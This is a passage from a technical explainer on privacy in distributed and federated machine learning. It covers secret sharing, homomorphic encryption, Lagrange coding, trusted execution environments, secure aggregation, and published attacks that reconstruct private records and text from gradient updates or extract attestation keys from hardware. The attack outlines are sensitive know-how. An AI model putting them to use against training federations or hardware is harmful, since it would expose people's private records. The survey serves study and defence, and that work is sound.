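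This run is hard to classify by whether it has a master. Every peer downloads the chosen updates and averages them itself, so nobody combines the results for the others. But the validator can exclude peers, as a master could. The peers also upload their individual updates to storage that the whole network can read. This would be a serious leak if the training data were hospital records, but it gives away almost nothing when the data is public web text.

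The copying test works only because the validator can read the text it assigned. In federated learning, a master could test a hospital's update on its own data, but it couldn't check whether the update fitted that hospital's records.

Pluralis Research, the company behind Pluralis-8B, relies more on checking the software. A gatekeeper program verifies each newcomer's software package before letting the newcomer join. Newcomers usually start with an outdated copy of the parameters, so for 400 steps they only receive averages, and for another 100 they train without influencing anyone else. Checking the package is probably weaker protection than testing the results, since volunteers control their own machines and may be able to alter the software.

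### Who gets the model

Every Covenant peer holds the complete model. The organisers released it under an open licence, so they had no reason to keep it from anyone. Avraham and colleagues want contributors to own the model jointly and profit from it, which won't work if any contributor can take a copy.

Pluralis-8B is therefore divided into seven stages, each with one or more layers, and each worker holds a single stage. Other nodes, called trainers, pass the text and activations from stage to stage but hold no parameters. Workers with the same stage average their parameters from time to time.

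Avraham and colleagues write that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". This seems right for an individual contributor, but seven contributors with different stages could pool them. The company's own nodes also save copies of the stages for newcomers to download, so the company could presumably assemble the whole model. Avraham and colleagues point to a further technique, Unextractable Protocol Models, as a way to make extraction from a node impossible.

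The averaging in this run was also more centralised than its name suggests. It used a form of all-reduce in which certain nodes, called reducers, each averaged one slice of the parameters for everyone. Any node could in principle be a reducer, but only the company's nodes were, because a volunteer who left halfway through would spoil that round of averaging. The company was in effect running a parameter server spread over several machines.

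### Hiding the records from the workers

An owner with private records needs the workers to compute on data that they can't read. Encrypting the network connection doesn't achieve this, because the worker decrypts whatever arrives. Four methods do, and each one asks the owner to trust something different:

| Method | What a worker receives | What the owner has to trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
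| Secret sharing | A random-looking share of every record | That the servers won't all pool their shares | Constant messages between servers |
| Homomorphic encryption | Encrypted records | The encryption | Very slow arithmetic |
| Lagrange coding | Records mixed with random numbers | That only a few workers collude | More workers, and polynomials only |
| Trusted execution environment | Encrypted records that only the protected program can open | The chip, its maker and anyone who can touch the machine | Modest extra running time |

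### Secret sharing

With two servers, the owner splits each number into two shares that add up to it in modular arithmetic. Working modulo 101, for example, means keeping only the remainder after division by 101, so the only numbers are 0 to 100. To hide 7, the owner draws a random number, say 58, and gives it to the first server. The second server gets 7 − 58 = −51, which is 50 modulo 101. The two shares add up to 108, which is 7 modulo 101, but either share alone is consistent with every possible secret.

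The servers can add two secrets without communicating, because each simply adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder. The owner prepares two random numbers, a and b, and their product, and splits all three into shares. To multiply x = 7 by y = 5, the servers tell each other only x − a and y − b. If a is 2 and b is 4, those differences are 5 and 1, which reveal nothing to servers that don't know a or b. The servers then use

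xy = (x − a)(y − b) + (x − a)b + (y − b)a + ab = 5 + 20 + 2 + 8 = 35

They do this with shares of a, b and ab, so each ends up with a share of 35 and neither sees the answer. Every multiplication needs a fresh a and b.

Training takes an enormous number of multiplications. The servers can handle many in one exchange, but they still have to communicate at every layer of the neural network, and comparing two hidden numbers takes several exchanges. They therefore need a fast connection to each other, yet they also need to be independent enough that they won't collude. Two servers that combine their shares can read all 60,000 pictures, compared with the 1,200 that a dishonest worker with an ordinary shard can leak.

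### Homomorphic encryption

Homomorphic encryption lets a worker compute on encrypted numbers and return an encrypted answer that only the owner can decrypt. A small example using RSA, an older encryption method, shows the principle. To encrypt a number, the owner cubes it and keeps the remainder after division by 33, so 2 becomes 8 and 4 becomes 31. A worker who sees only 8 and 31 multiplies them to get 248, then divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 17. The owner decrypts 17 by raising it to the seventh power and again taking the remainder after division by 33, which gives 8, the product of 2 and 4.

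RSA in this simple form supports multiplication but not addition, and anyone can check a guess at an encrypted number by encrypting the guess and comparing the two. The schemes that suit machine learning support both operations and mix fresh randomness into every encrypted number. The randomness acts as noise, which grows with each multiplication until the owner can no longer decrypt the result. Before that happens, the worker has to refresh the numbers through a slow procedure called bootstrapping.

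With homomorphic encryption, the owner doesn't have to trust the worker with the data or use a second server. But training on encrypted data is typically slower by several orders of magnitude, which rules it out for large networks. The model also becomes encrypted during training, because a gradient computed from encrypted records is itself encrypted. If the owner decrypts the model after every round and sends it back unencrypted, the next round takes less computation, but the worker can then see the model.

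### Lagrange coding

Lagrange coding hides a record on a line or curve and gives each worker a different point on it. Suppose the owner wants workers to square 7 without learning that number. The owner draws a random number, 3, and finds the straight line that has the value 7 at z = 1 and 3 at z = 2. That line is u(z) = 11 − 4z. Three workers then receive points from further along it:

| Worker | Receives | Returns its square |
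|---|---|---|
| First | u(3) = −1 | 1 |
| Second | u(4) = −5 | 25 |
| Third | u(5) = −9 | 81 |

Squaring the formula for a straight line gives the formula for a parabola, and three points are enough to determine a parabola. The owner knows its height at 3, 4 and 5 and wants its height at 1, where the 7 was hidden. Lagrange's interpolation formula multiplies each known height by a weight. The weight for the point at 3 is

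(1 − 4)(1 − 5) / ((3 − 4)(3 − 5)) = 12 / 2 = 6

The other two weights are −8 and 3, so the owner calculates 6 × 1 − 8 × 25 + 3 × 81 = 49, which is 7 squared.

In general, the owner can pack K records and T random numbers into one polynomial. If the workers apply a function of degree d, the owner needs d(K + T − 1) + 1 results, which here is 2 × (1 + 1 − 1) + 1 = 3. With four workers, the owner could either ignore the slowest or detect that one of the four results was false. With five, the owner could find the false result and correct it.

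T is the number of workers that can collude without learning anything. With one random number, a single worker can't recover the 7, but any two can draw the line through their points and read off the 7 at z = 1.

With ordinary numbers, even a single worker learns something about the hidden record. If x is the record and r the random number, the first worker receives the share 2r − x. Suppose x and r are whole numbers from 0 to 10. A share of −1 then reveals that x is odd, and a share of 20 reveals that r is 10 and x is 0. A wider range for r makes such revealing shares rarer but can't eliminate them, because it is impossible to choose among all whole numbers with equal probability.

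Exact secrecy therefore needs a finite field, which is a finite set of numbers where one can add, subtract, multiply and divide (except by zero). The whole numbers from 0 to 100 form one if arithmetic is modulo 101. The owner draws r from these 101 numbers with equal probability. For every possible x, exactly one r gives the share that the worker sees, so the share carries no information about x. In the example, the three shares become 100, 96 and 92, their squares modulo 101 are still 1, 25 and 81, and the owner still gets 49.

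Neural networks are hard to run in a finite field because their parameters are fractions. The owner could multiply everything by 100, so that 0.37 becomes 37. Squaring 37 gives 1,369, which is 0.1369 multiplied by 10,000, and squaring again raises the scaling factor to 100 million. Any result larger than the field wraps round and becomes meaningless, so the owner has to choose a very large field or round the numbers coarsely.

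The function also has to be a polynomial. The gradient of the rent model, x(θx − y), is one, but most neural networks use functions that aren't, such as ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with 0. If the three workers apply ReLU to −1, −5 and −9, they all return 0. Interpolation then gives 0 at z = 1, where the correct answer is ReLU(7) = 7. Adding workers doesn't solve this, because ReLU has a sharp corner and polynomials are smooth. The numbers in a finite field also wrap around, so they have no natural division into positive and negative.

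An owner can replace ReLU with a polynomial such as the square, but the degree doubles at each layer. Ten layers give a polynomial of degree 1,024, and hiding one number with one random number then takes 1,025 workers. The owner could instead decode and re-encode the results after every layer, which takes many more messages. Martínez-Luaña and colleagues add that Lagrange coding becomes numerically unstable with fractions or with many nodes. Their method works on ordinary numbers, but its answers are approximate and it leaks a small, bounded amount of information.

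### Trusted execution environments

A trusted execution environment leaves the arithmetic alone and relies on the processor to keep the records hidden. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected program and stops other software on the machine from reading it, including software that the machine's operator controls. The owner still needs to know that the protected area exists and that the right program is running inside it, which is the purpose of attestation:

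1. The worker's processor loads the training program into the protected area and computes a short fingerprint of its code and starting state.
2. The processor signs the fingerprint with a secret key that only a genuine chip should have.
3. The owner checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and compares the fingerprint with that of the program it expects.
4. If both are right, the owner sends the program the key to decrypt its shard.

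Attestation also helps against false results, since a worker that runs the approved program can't simply make up an answer.

Intel's older system, SGX, protects a single application, while its newer system, TDX, protects an entire virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. In *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning*, Casella (2025) notes that TDX makes existing programs easier to move but requires the owner to trust more: the operating system, all the applications on it and the virtual machine's administrators.

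Casella also measured how much the protection slows training. One master and three other nodes, each on its own server, trained two image networks on three datasets for 100 rounds. Every node trained on its own data, as in federated learning, but the protection adds the same kind of processor work when an owner distributes the records. With TDX and encrypted connections, training took between 13 and 47 per cent longer. For example, training ResNet-18 on one set of colour pictures took 86 minutes instead of 70. In earlier tests on different machines, SGX with encrypted connections had added between 60 and 110 per cent to the training time.

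These figures are for ordinary processors and small networks. The first generation of trusted execution environments didn't work with GPUs, and training a large model needs GPUs with their own protection, such as Nvidia's Confidential Computing. Casella's percentages may not apply to such training.

### Attacks on the hardware

The keys that sign attestations are an obvious target. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix disclosed an attack called TEE.fail. According to SecurityWeek, the attacker places an interposer between the processor and its memory and records the traffic. Earlier estimates put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. The researchers built theirs from off-the-shelf parts for under $1,000 (The Hacker News, 2025).

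The recorded traffic is encrypted, but Intel and AMD use deterministic encryption, so writing the same value to the same place in memory always produces the same encrypted value. An observer can spot these repetitions and use them to infer the original values. The researchers extracted secret keys from both companies' systems, in some cases including attestation keys from fully updated machines.

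With an attestation key, an attacker can run the training program outside the protected area, sign a statement that it is inside, and wait for the owner to send the decryption key. The researchers also used the stolen keys to run AI workloads without Nvidia's GPU protection while still passing attestation. Neither Intel nor AMD intends to issue a fix, according to SC Media.

Other attacks also target the memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's system for protecting virtual machines, lists BadRAM and Battering RAM. Both rely on memory aliasing, where two different addresses lead to the same piece of memory. Battering RAM uses a cheap interposer too.

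Georgia Tech's *TEE.fail* describes these environments as a way to get privacy on remote servers that users don't control. Its attack requires physical access to the machine, so how much it matters depends on who runs the workers. In a large provider's data centre, an attacker would have to get past the guards or be an employee with access to the servers, whereas a stranger who trains on a PC at home can open the case undisturbed.

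An attacker doesn't always need physical access, though. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents BadFuse, a software-only attack on EPYC Milan, the first generation of AMD processors with SEV-SNP. AMD ties its attestation keys to the chip's firmware version, so a chip running old, flawed firmware can't pass for an updated one. BadFuse exploits old firmware to extract the secret seed from which the chip derives these keys. An attacker with the seed can produce the key for a newer version, and an owner who checks the attestation signature will wrongly conclude the machine is up to date.

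Some researchers want to add evidence about where a machine is and who is responsible for it. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) aims to assure users that a protected virtual machine is running in a data centre, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that an organisation endorse the machines as a defence against physical attacks. Both would help an owner who rents from an established provider, but the owner would again have to place some trust in the operator, which the hardware was supposed to make unnecessary. They offer little to an owner who wants to use gaming PCs, because no organisation secures the homes where those PCs are kept.

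## Many owners and one master: federated learning and what its updates reveal

In federated learning the owners keep their records, and the master sends out only the model. Zhu, Huang and Xie (2024), in *Privacy Attack in Federated Learning is Not Easy*, describe the standard method, federated averaging, as three steps that repeat every round:

1. The master sends the current global model to the owners.
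2. Each owner trains that model on its own records, usually for several steps, and returns the changed parameters.
3. The master averages the returned parameters, weighting each owner's by its number of records. The result is the next global model.

Suppose two clinics take part, one with 100 records and one with 300. After local training, a certain parameter is 0.2 in the smaller clinic's model and 0.6 in the larger clinic's. The master computes

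(100 × 0.2 + 300 × 0.6) / 400 = 0.5

A plain average would be 0.4 and would give each record at the smaller clinic three times the influence of a record at the larger one.

Local training can take many steps. If the larger clinic uses mini-batches of 30 and goes through its records five times, it takes 50 steps before it returns anything. In a simpler variant called FedSGD, each owner computes one gradient over all its records and returns it straight away. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a survey of leaks from updates with new experiments, points out that researchers often test attacks on FedSGD, although practical systems train for many steps before returning an update.

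### Unlike data

The owner of a central dataset can shuffle it before cutting it into shards, so that every worker gets a similar mixture. Separate owners can't shuffle their records together, so each local model may train on very different data. One hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly old people, and a phone holds one person's writing. Local training fits each model to its owner's records, and the models drift further apart the longer it continues.

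In the rent example, the best θ for machine A's two flats is 2.2, and the best for B's is 2.04. If A and B belong to different landlords and each trains until it reaches its own best value, the average is 2.12, but the best value for all four flats together is 2.07. Another round doesn't help, because both landlords start from 2.12 and end up at 2.2 and 2.04 again. Taking fewer local steps per round reduces the error but requires more rounds.

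Large language models have the same problem. Owners often fine-tune them with LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small added matrices. *FEDSPY-LLM* (Meerza, Wang and Liu, 2026) notes that LoRA can converge more slowly when the owners' data differ a lot, and that researchers have developed several variants to address this.

### What the master and the owners see

For five hospitals with an outside firm as master, and no added protection, the exposure table is:

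| Party | Raw data | Individual updates | Global model during training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each hospital (data owner) | Its own | Its own | Every version | Yes |
| The firm (master) | None | All five, with the sender known | Every version | Yes |
| Recipient of the model | None | None | None | Yes |

The table has no row for workers because the hospitals do their own computing. The firm never receives a patient's record, but if it reconstructs one from an update, it also knows which hospital the patient went to. The other hospitals are in a weaker position than the firm because they see only the global model, which mixes everyone's contributions, but they can still learn more than the table shows.

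### How an update can contain a record

Suppose a unit in the first layer of a neural network has two inputs. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds a number called the bias, so its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b. Suppose also that a hospital trains the network on a single record, (2, 5), and that the slope of the loss with respect to the unit's output is 0.3.

A small increase in w₁ raises the output by twice as much, because x₁ is 2, so the gradient for w₁ is 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. For w₂ it is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5. The bias is added directly to the output, so its gradient is 0.3. The master receives these gradients, divides the weight gradient (0.6, 1.5) by the bias gradient 0.3, and gets (2, 5), the hospital's record.

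*No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general formula, which works for any number of inputs, provided the record activates the unit and the bias gradient isn't zero.

Dividing the weight gradient by the bias gradient no longer recovers a patient's record when the hospital averages its gradients over a batch. Suppose the hospital adds a second record, (4, 1), for which the slope is 0.1. That record alone gives a weight gradient of (0.4, 0.1) and a bias gradient of 0.1. The hospital sends the averages over both records, (0.5, 0.8) and 0.2, and the master's division gives (2.5, 4). This is a mixture of three parts of the first record to one part of the second, and matches neither patient.

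But many networks pass the unit's output through ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. A record whose output is negative then adds nothing to that unit's gradient. If (4, 1) is such a record, the averages are (0.3, 0.75) and 0.15, and the division gives (2, 5) again. So even in a large batch, a record is exposed if it is the only one to give some unit a positive output.

Gradients can also leak a record's label. A classifier gives each class a probability, and the gradient for a class's score is that probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. If the model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the second is correct, the gradients are 0.5, −0.7 and 0.2. As Zhu and colleagues explain, the only negative gradient belongs to the correct class. This rule works for one record, and other methods estimate how often each label occurs in a batch.

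### Reconstruction by matching gradients

For most networks and batches, the attacker can't recover the input by division and has to search for it. To recover a picture, the attacker starts with random pixels, feeds them to the model and computes their gradient. Then the attacker changes the pixels slightly to bring this gradient closer to the one the owner sent, and repeats until the two gradients nearly match. This is like training, except that the parameters stay fixed and the input changes. Many attackers also use general knowledge, for example that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours, or search only among pictures an image generator can produce.

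A perfect match doesn't prove that the attacker has found the right record. In the rent model at θ = 1, a one-room flat at 300 euros has the gradient 1 × (1 − 3) = −2, and a two-room flat at the same rent has the gradient 2 × (2 − 3) = −2. Du and colleagues prove that such ambiguity always exists when the batch contains more numbers than the model has parameters. A few small pictures contain far fewer numbers than a large network has parameters, but in practice the search fails well below that limit. When Du and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 100 pictures at various resolutions, the attacks did well only with fewer than about 30 pictures, each smaller than 64 by 64 pixels.

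Local steps cause a different difficulty. In the rent example, machine A's gradient was −3 at its first step and −2.25 at its second, because θ had moved in between. The master receives only the total change in θ, which corresponds to −5.25. Even if the number of steps is known, dividing by two gives −2.625, while the gradient at the starting point was −3. A search for flats that give a gradient of −2.625 at the starting point will therefore find the wrong ones.

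Du and colleagues measured the effect on batches of four small colour pictures. Their score is 0 for identical pictures, and they treat a picture as unrecognisable above 0.1. A standard attack scored 0.019 after one local step, 0.12 after two and 0.25 after eight. An attack that searched with an image generator scored 0.075 after one step and 0.20 after eight. Both attacks failed when the owner split its data into ten mini-batches, and knowing the mini-batch size made little difference.

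The attacks also worked only early in training, and the recovered images tended to lack the details that make a picture private. In one test, the attackers recovered the outline of a clock but not the time it showed.

### When the master alters the model

An honest-but-curious master can only study the updates it receives, but a malicious master can also send out a model designed to make those updates reveal more about the owners' data.

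Diana and colleagues do this with the division trick. Their malicious master gives many first-layer units the same weights but different biases, so that each unit responds only to records whose weighted sum is above its threshold. Suppose three records have weighted sums of 3, 7 and 12, and two units have thresholds of 5 and 10. The records with 7 and 12 activate the first unit, but only the record with 12 activates the second. The difference between the two units' gradients comes from the record with 7 alone, so applying the division trick to that difference recovers the record exactly. The master doesn't know in advance where to set the thresholds, so it adjusts them over several rounds.

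They also add a test that the master can use to check whether a slice between two thresholds contains exactly one record. This matters for tables of numbers because a false row of ages and incomes looks as plausible as a true one, whereas a badly reconstructed photograph is visibly wrong. The attack assumes that owners take a single step on the full batch and load the model they receive without checking it.

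Wang and Li (2025) argue in *Hear No Evil* that owners could check for attacks by a malicious master, and that such an attack can't be both highly effective and hard to detect. Some attackers insert an extra layer at the front of the network, but common software either refuses to load parameters for a layer that the owner's copy doesn't have or silently ignores them. Others change only the parameters, for instance so that the early layers pass the picture through untouched. Inspecting the parameters reveals this change.

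SEER, a 2024 attack in which the master trains the manipulation into the model instead of writing it in by hand, is the hardest case for Wang and Li. It can extract a picture from a batch of 512. But it needs batch normalisation, which many federated systems avoid, and it is much less effective when owners take several local steps. Wang and Li also propose a statistical check that an owner can run on the parameters before training starts.

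Newer attacks may change this. *ARES* (2026) describes one that handles large batches without changing the architecture, so the loading software wouldn't stop it. It is unclear whether Wang and Li's statistical check would catch it. Diana and colleagues' attack uses many units with identical weights, which should be easy to detect.

A hospital with its own technical staff can do this checking, but the owner of a phone realistically can't. The company that acts as master for a phone keyboard also writes the software that would have to do the checking. Detection is therefore a much better argument for federations of organisations than for federations of phones.

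### Attacks on language models

Text is made of discrete words, so an attacker trying to reconstruct it has only a limited vocabulary to choose from and can test each candidate. Text might still seem harder to reconstruct than pictures, because a picture with slightly wrong pixels is recognisable, while there is no word halfway between "kidney" and "liver".

A language model represents each token by a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient of a linear layer is built out of the embeddings that went through it, so the attacker can use it to rule out tokens. If embeddings had only three numbers, they would be points in ordinary space. The embeddings of a two-token text would then lie in one plane with the origin, and the attacker could compute that plane from the gradient. Any token whose embedding is outside the plane wasn't in the text. With three tokens, the embeddings usually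 span the whole space, and the test excludes nothing.

DAGER, an attack published in 2024, uses this test on real models, where embeddings are much longer. GPT-2's have 768 numbers, so DAGER can work on a few hundred tokens but becomes less reliable as the number of tokens approaches 768. It also fails if the gradient is slightly inaccurate, because the right tokens no longer lie exactly in the plane.

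Kalikman, Petrov and colleagues (2026), in *TIGER*, replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. Their attack moves candidate embeddings gradually closer to the plane and picks the nearest real tokens at the end, so a small inaccuracy doesn't rule out the right answer. They tested it on Gemma-3-4B-IT, a model from Google with about 4 billion parameters, using passages of 16 tokens. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures how many tokens the reconstruction shares with the original, up to 100:

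| Passages in the batch | Attack | No noise | Noise of 0.00001 | Noise of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DAGER | 93.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | TIGER | 98.8 | 97.4 | 71.1 |
| 8 | DAGER | 85.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8 | TIGER | 92.2 | 83.9 | 19.4 |

Kalikman and colleagues stopped at a noise level of 0.001 to stay in the range where the model still learns. But in their own fine-tuning test, accuracy hardly changed until the noise exceeded 0.01. An owner could therefore probably add ten times as much noise as the highest level in the table with little loss of accuracy. The results in the table already get much worse as the noise increases, at least for batches.

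They also attacked EmbeddingGemma-300M, an encoder, a model in which every token influences all the others. Here the attacker has to recover the whole text at once instead of token by token. ROUGE-1 was 90.8 for one passage and 60.3 for a batch of 16. The lowest noise level cut the score for one passage to 48.1.

Li and Li (2026), in *SOMP*, focus on large batches. Their attack generates many plausible sentences, computes the gradient of each, and searches for a small set whose gradients add up to the observed one. On GPT-J-6B, with batches of eight film reviews, it reached a ROUGE-1 score of 88.4, compared with 69.3 for DAGER. With 16 reviews, it scored 76.4 and DAGER 31.6 on a stricter measure. (Li and Li label this measure ROUGE-L, but their appendix labels the corresponding figures for smaller batches ROUGE-2, which counts pairs of neighbouring words.) They report that the attack still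 recovered some meaningful text from batches of 128.

Their most surprising result was that they could still recover a GPT-2 client's film reviews after the client had gone through them several times before returning an update. ROUGE-1 was 99.1 after two passes and still 95.7 after 20, whereas the pictures Du and colleagues reconstructed had become unrecognisable after a handful of local steps.

The learning rate probably explains much of the difference. Li and Li used 0.0001, which is normal for fine-tuning, and a rate ten times lower made the attack slightly more accurate. At a low rate, the model barely changes between steps, so each gradient is almost the same as the one before. In the rent example, the average of A's two gradients was −2.625 with a learning rate of 0.1. With a rate of 0.001, it would be −2.996, which an attacker could treat as −3.

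Owners who fine-tune a language model often train only a small part of it. *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models* (Chen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that their updates can still leak nearly all of the training data. An adapter is a small trainable module inside a frozen model. It compresses each embedding into a shorter list of numbers, called the bottleneck, and expands it again. In the design that Chen and Luo's team attack, one adapter sits directly behind the embeddings. Since the embeddings are frozen, the master knows exactly what each token looks like when it enters the adapter, and can check every token in the vocabulary against the gradient. It then uses a second adapter deeper in the model to assemble the tokens into sentences.

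Chen and colleagues tested this on BERT, GPT2-Large and Qwen2.5-7B with three sets of short texts. For Qwen, the ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 scores were 100 on all three, even with 128 texts in a batch. GPT2-Large matched that on one dataset, but on the other two its scores fell from about 100 with 32 texts to 0 with 64. They suspect this is because GPT models read text in only one direction. The bottleneck also seems a likely cause, because they prove that it limits how many independent tokens the gradient can represent, and Qwen's adapter had the largest bottleneck.

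Dropping the smallest 90 per cent of the gradient's entries before sending it still left the attack with a success rate of 60 to 65 per cent. Adding strong noise stopped it but made the model useless. Chen and colleagues say the attack wouldn't directly apply to other ways of training a small part of a model. Meerza and colleagues' FEDSPY-LLM targets one of these, a federated variant of LoRA, and they report good reconstructions there with batches as large as 128.

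### An attack by a fellow participant

In all these attacks on language models, the attacker sees one owner's update, as the master does. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients During Federated Learning* (Shrikanth, Dambalkar and colleagues, 2026) showed that a participant who sees only the global model can recover other participants' sentences word for word.

The attacker follows the protocol and trains on its own text like everyone else. It receives the global model before and after the round. If it knows the learning rate, it can calculate the average gradient from the difference between the two. It then subtracts its own share, as the owner of A could do in the rent example to find B's gradient.

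With more than two participants, the attacker still has a mixture of many people's sentences, which it separates in a loop:

1. It lists the tokens in the other participants' text. In some models each token has its own row in the table of embeddings, and only the rows of tokens that occurred have a gradient other than zero.
2. It builds candidate sentences from these tokens, one token at a time. It prefers continuations that fit the gradient of the model's output layer and that sound fluent.
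3. It computes the gradient that each candidate would have caused. If a sentence was really in the data, the contributions of its tokens should all be present in the mixture at the same strength. The attacker accepts a candidate only if at least three different tokens pass this test, including one near the end.
4. It subtracts the gradients of the accepted sentences from the mixture and starts again with what is left.

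The subtraction in step 4, which Shrikanth and colleagues call peeling, lets the attacker recover many more sentences. In one test on Pythia-160M, a small open language model, four other participants each contributed 32 sentences from film reviews, cut off at 16 tokens. The first pass recovered 51 of the 128 sentences exactly. Seven more passes brought the total to 100, and the attacker accepted no false sentences.

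The attack had 100 per cent precision, meaning that every sentence the attacker accepted was one that somebody had trained on. The attacker recovered up to 80.2 per cent of the sentences in mixtures with up to four times as many tokens as there are numbers in each of the model's embeddings, a range in which DAGER's test no longer works. When the model was trained on emails from Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, the recovered sentences included names, phone numbers, a street address and remarks about a doctor's appointment.

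DAGER, SOMP and a third earlier attack recovered no complete sentence in any of these settings. This is partly because DAGER can't recover the last token of a text in this kind of training, and Shrikanth and colleagues counted only exact sentences. Their attack also did better in nearly all settings on measures that give credit for partial matches.

The attack depends on several conditions:

- The participants fine-tune the whole model, not just an adapter.
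- The master takes a plain or weighted average of raw gradients and sends out the result. When it instead used FedAdam, which rescales the average before applying it, the attacker recovered nothing. Shrikanth and colleagues warn that an attack designed for FedAdam might still work.
- The model has a "parallel-residual" design, like Pythia and GPT-J. Two parts of each block work side by side on the same input, so one part of the first block sees each token without its context, and the attacker can calculate exactly what it contributed.
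- The sentences are short. On emails, the attacker recovered everything with limits of up to 48 tokens. With a limit of 96 tokens, it recovered far fewer sentences, and only two thirds of those it accepted were correct.
- Nobody adds noise. Even the lowest level that Shrikanth and colleagues tried reduced the recovery to zero.

The attack still works without the third condition, but less well. On GPT-2, which has a different design, a reduced version of the attack accepted 57 sentences across all tests, of which 38 were exact. On Mistral-7B, it recovered 7 of 32 short sentences.

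Clipping, which limits the size of each gradient, left the number of recovered sentences unchanged at 100. Shrikanth and colleagues also tried 20 combinations of learning rate and number of local steps, and none changed that number. Secure aggregation wouldn't help either, because it hides individual updates and this attacker works from their average.

The attacker has one disadvantage compared with the master, because the mixture doesn't show who contributed which sentence. But if the text includes an email with a signature, the attacker can identify the contributor from the signature.

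The attacker recovers less when the mixture contains more text. With 512 short sentences from the other participants, the share recovered fell to a little over 40 per cent, and in the largest tests it approached zero. Whether the extra sentences came from more participants or from bigger batches made little difference. A round with thousands of phones is therefore safer from this attack than one with five law firms, as long as each phone contributes a similar amount of text.

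### How realistic are the attacks?

Several studies have reached nearly the opposite conclusion to the one drawn from the 2026 attacks. Zhu and colleagues ran nine attacks, eight by the master and one by a participant, in a federated system where owners took several local steps on batches. None effectively recovered private data, even without a defence. The most successful attack inserted two extra layers at the front of the network, but this also made the trained model considerably worse.

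*Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) goes further, concluding that reconstruction "appears improbable" for networks tuned for performance, even when the batch is a single picture. In its tests, an honest-but-curious master searched for pictures that matched the gradients of modern image networks. All three object detectors in the study resisted the attack when owners trained them in the normal way. One became vulnerable when its owners trained it in the mode meant for making predictions, a settings mistake that an attacker cannot count on.

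Some people who design attacks share the doubts. *SPEAR++* (2025), which introduces a faster attack, says it is "poorly understood when such attacks pose a realistic threat".

These results don't really contradict those of 2026, because the owners were training different models on different data. The sceptical studies are about pictures. Du and colleagues did consider text, and judged in 2024 that the attacks posed a limited threat to language models, but SOMP, TIGER and the attack by a fellow participant all came later. Small errors in many pixels add up to a blur, but a token is either right or wrong, so an attacker who gets close enough can pick the correct token and, as Shrikanth and colleagues do, subtract it without leaving an error.

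Fine-tuning is also easier to attack than training from scratch. The learning rate is low, so local steps give less protection, and everyone starts from a published model that the attacker can study. The protection that Du and colleagues found in local steps may hold for an image network trained at a high learning rate but mostly disappear for a language model trained at a very low one.

The two groups also use different measures of success. Studies of pictures usually report how closely, on average, the reconstructions resemble the originals. But a hospital would be in trouble if an attacker recovered just one exact sentence about one patient. Diana and colleagues similarly argue that recovering 10 per cent of the records is a serious breach if the attacker knows which 10 per cent are correct.

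The sceptics still have a strong argument about scale, and it applies to text as well. The largest mixture Shrikanth and colleagues attacked had 65,536 tokens, and they recovered almost nothing from mixtures with far more tokens than the embeddings had dimensions. If a hospital trains on 2,000 letters of 300 tokens each before it sends an update, that update covers 600,000 tokens, about nine times the largest mixture they attacked. None of the 2026 experiments comes close to this size, and all used research datasets instead of a working federation.

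The evidence is fairly convincing that an honest-but-curious master will recover little from a modern network trained on pictures after several local steps. When a few organisations fine-tune a language model on short texts and send small, unprotected updates, it is sensible to assume that the master can read some of the text, and that with certain models the other participants can too. Most of what companies and hospitals might want to do, such as fine-tuning on long documents with large updates, falls between these cases, and nobody has shown whether attacks can work there.

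An owner can at least find out which case it is in before joining. It needs to know how many tokens or pictures each update will cover, the learning rate, which parameters it will train, and whether the master will send back a plain average. Some of these are easy to change. The hospital with 2,000 letters, for example, is much easier for the master and the other participants to attack if it sends an update after every 16 letters than if it sends one after all 2,000.

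## Limiting what the master and the other nodes learn

When five hospitals train a model with an outside firm as master, secure aggregation lets the firm learn the sum of their updates without seeing any single one. Differential privacy limits, by means of random noise, how much the result can depend on any one person. They change different entries in the exposure table:

| Who sees what | No protection | Secure aggregation | Noise added by the firm |
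|---|---|---|---|
| The firm: individual updates | All five | Only their sum | All five |
| The firm: global model during training | Every version | Every version | Every version, with and without noise |
| The hospitals: global model during training | Every version | Every version | Every version, with noise |
| The recipient: final model | Exact | Exact | With noise |

### Masks that cancel

Suppose nodes A, B and C hold the numbers 4, 7 and 9, and the master needs only their sum, 20. Each pair of nodes agrees on a secret number, called a mask, which one node adds to its number and the other subtracts from its own. A and B agree on 5, A and C on 2, and B and C on 3.

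| Node | Holds | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | +5 − 2 | 7 |
| B | 7 | −5 + 3 | 5 |
| C | 9 | +2 − 3 | 8 |

The master adds 7, 5 and 8 and gets 20, because each mask occurs once with a plus and once with a minus.

Small masks would reveal some information, so the nodes use modular arithmetic, as in secret sharing, and draw each mask from the whole range of possible numbers. Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data*, point out that the messages then look completely random to the master, except that they add up to the right total.

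A real update needs a mask for every parameter, and the nodes have to round their parameters to whole numbers first. Mehmood, Tatsis and colleagues (2026) found in *DisAgg* that rounding hardly affects the model if the modulus is at least 2³², about 4.3 billion. The master can also compute a weighted average if each node multiplies its update by its number of records and sends both the result and that number, masked. The master then divides the sum of the weighted updates by the total number of records.

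A single update from a phone keyboard can reveal which words its user typed. Bonawitz and colleagues note that the sum of users' updates shows the master only that at least one user typed a given word.

### Agreeing on masks through the master

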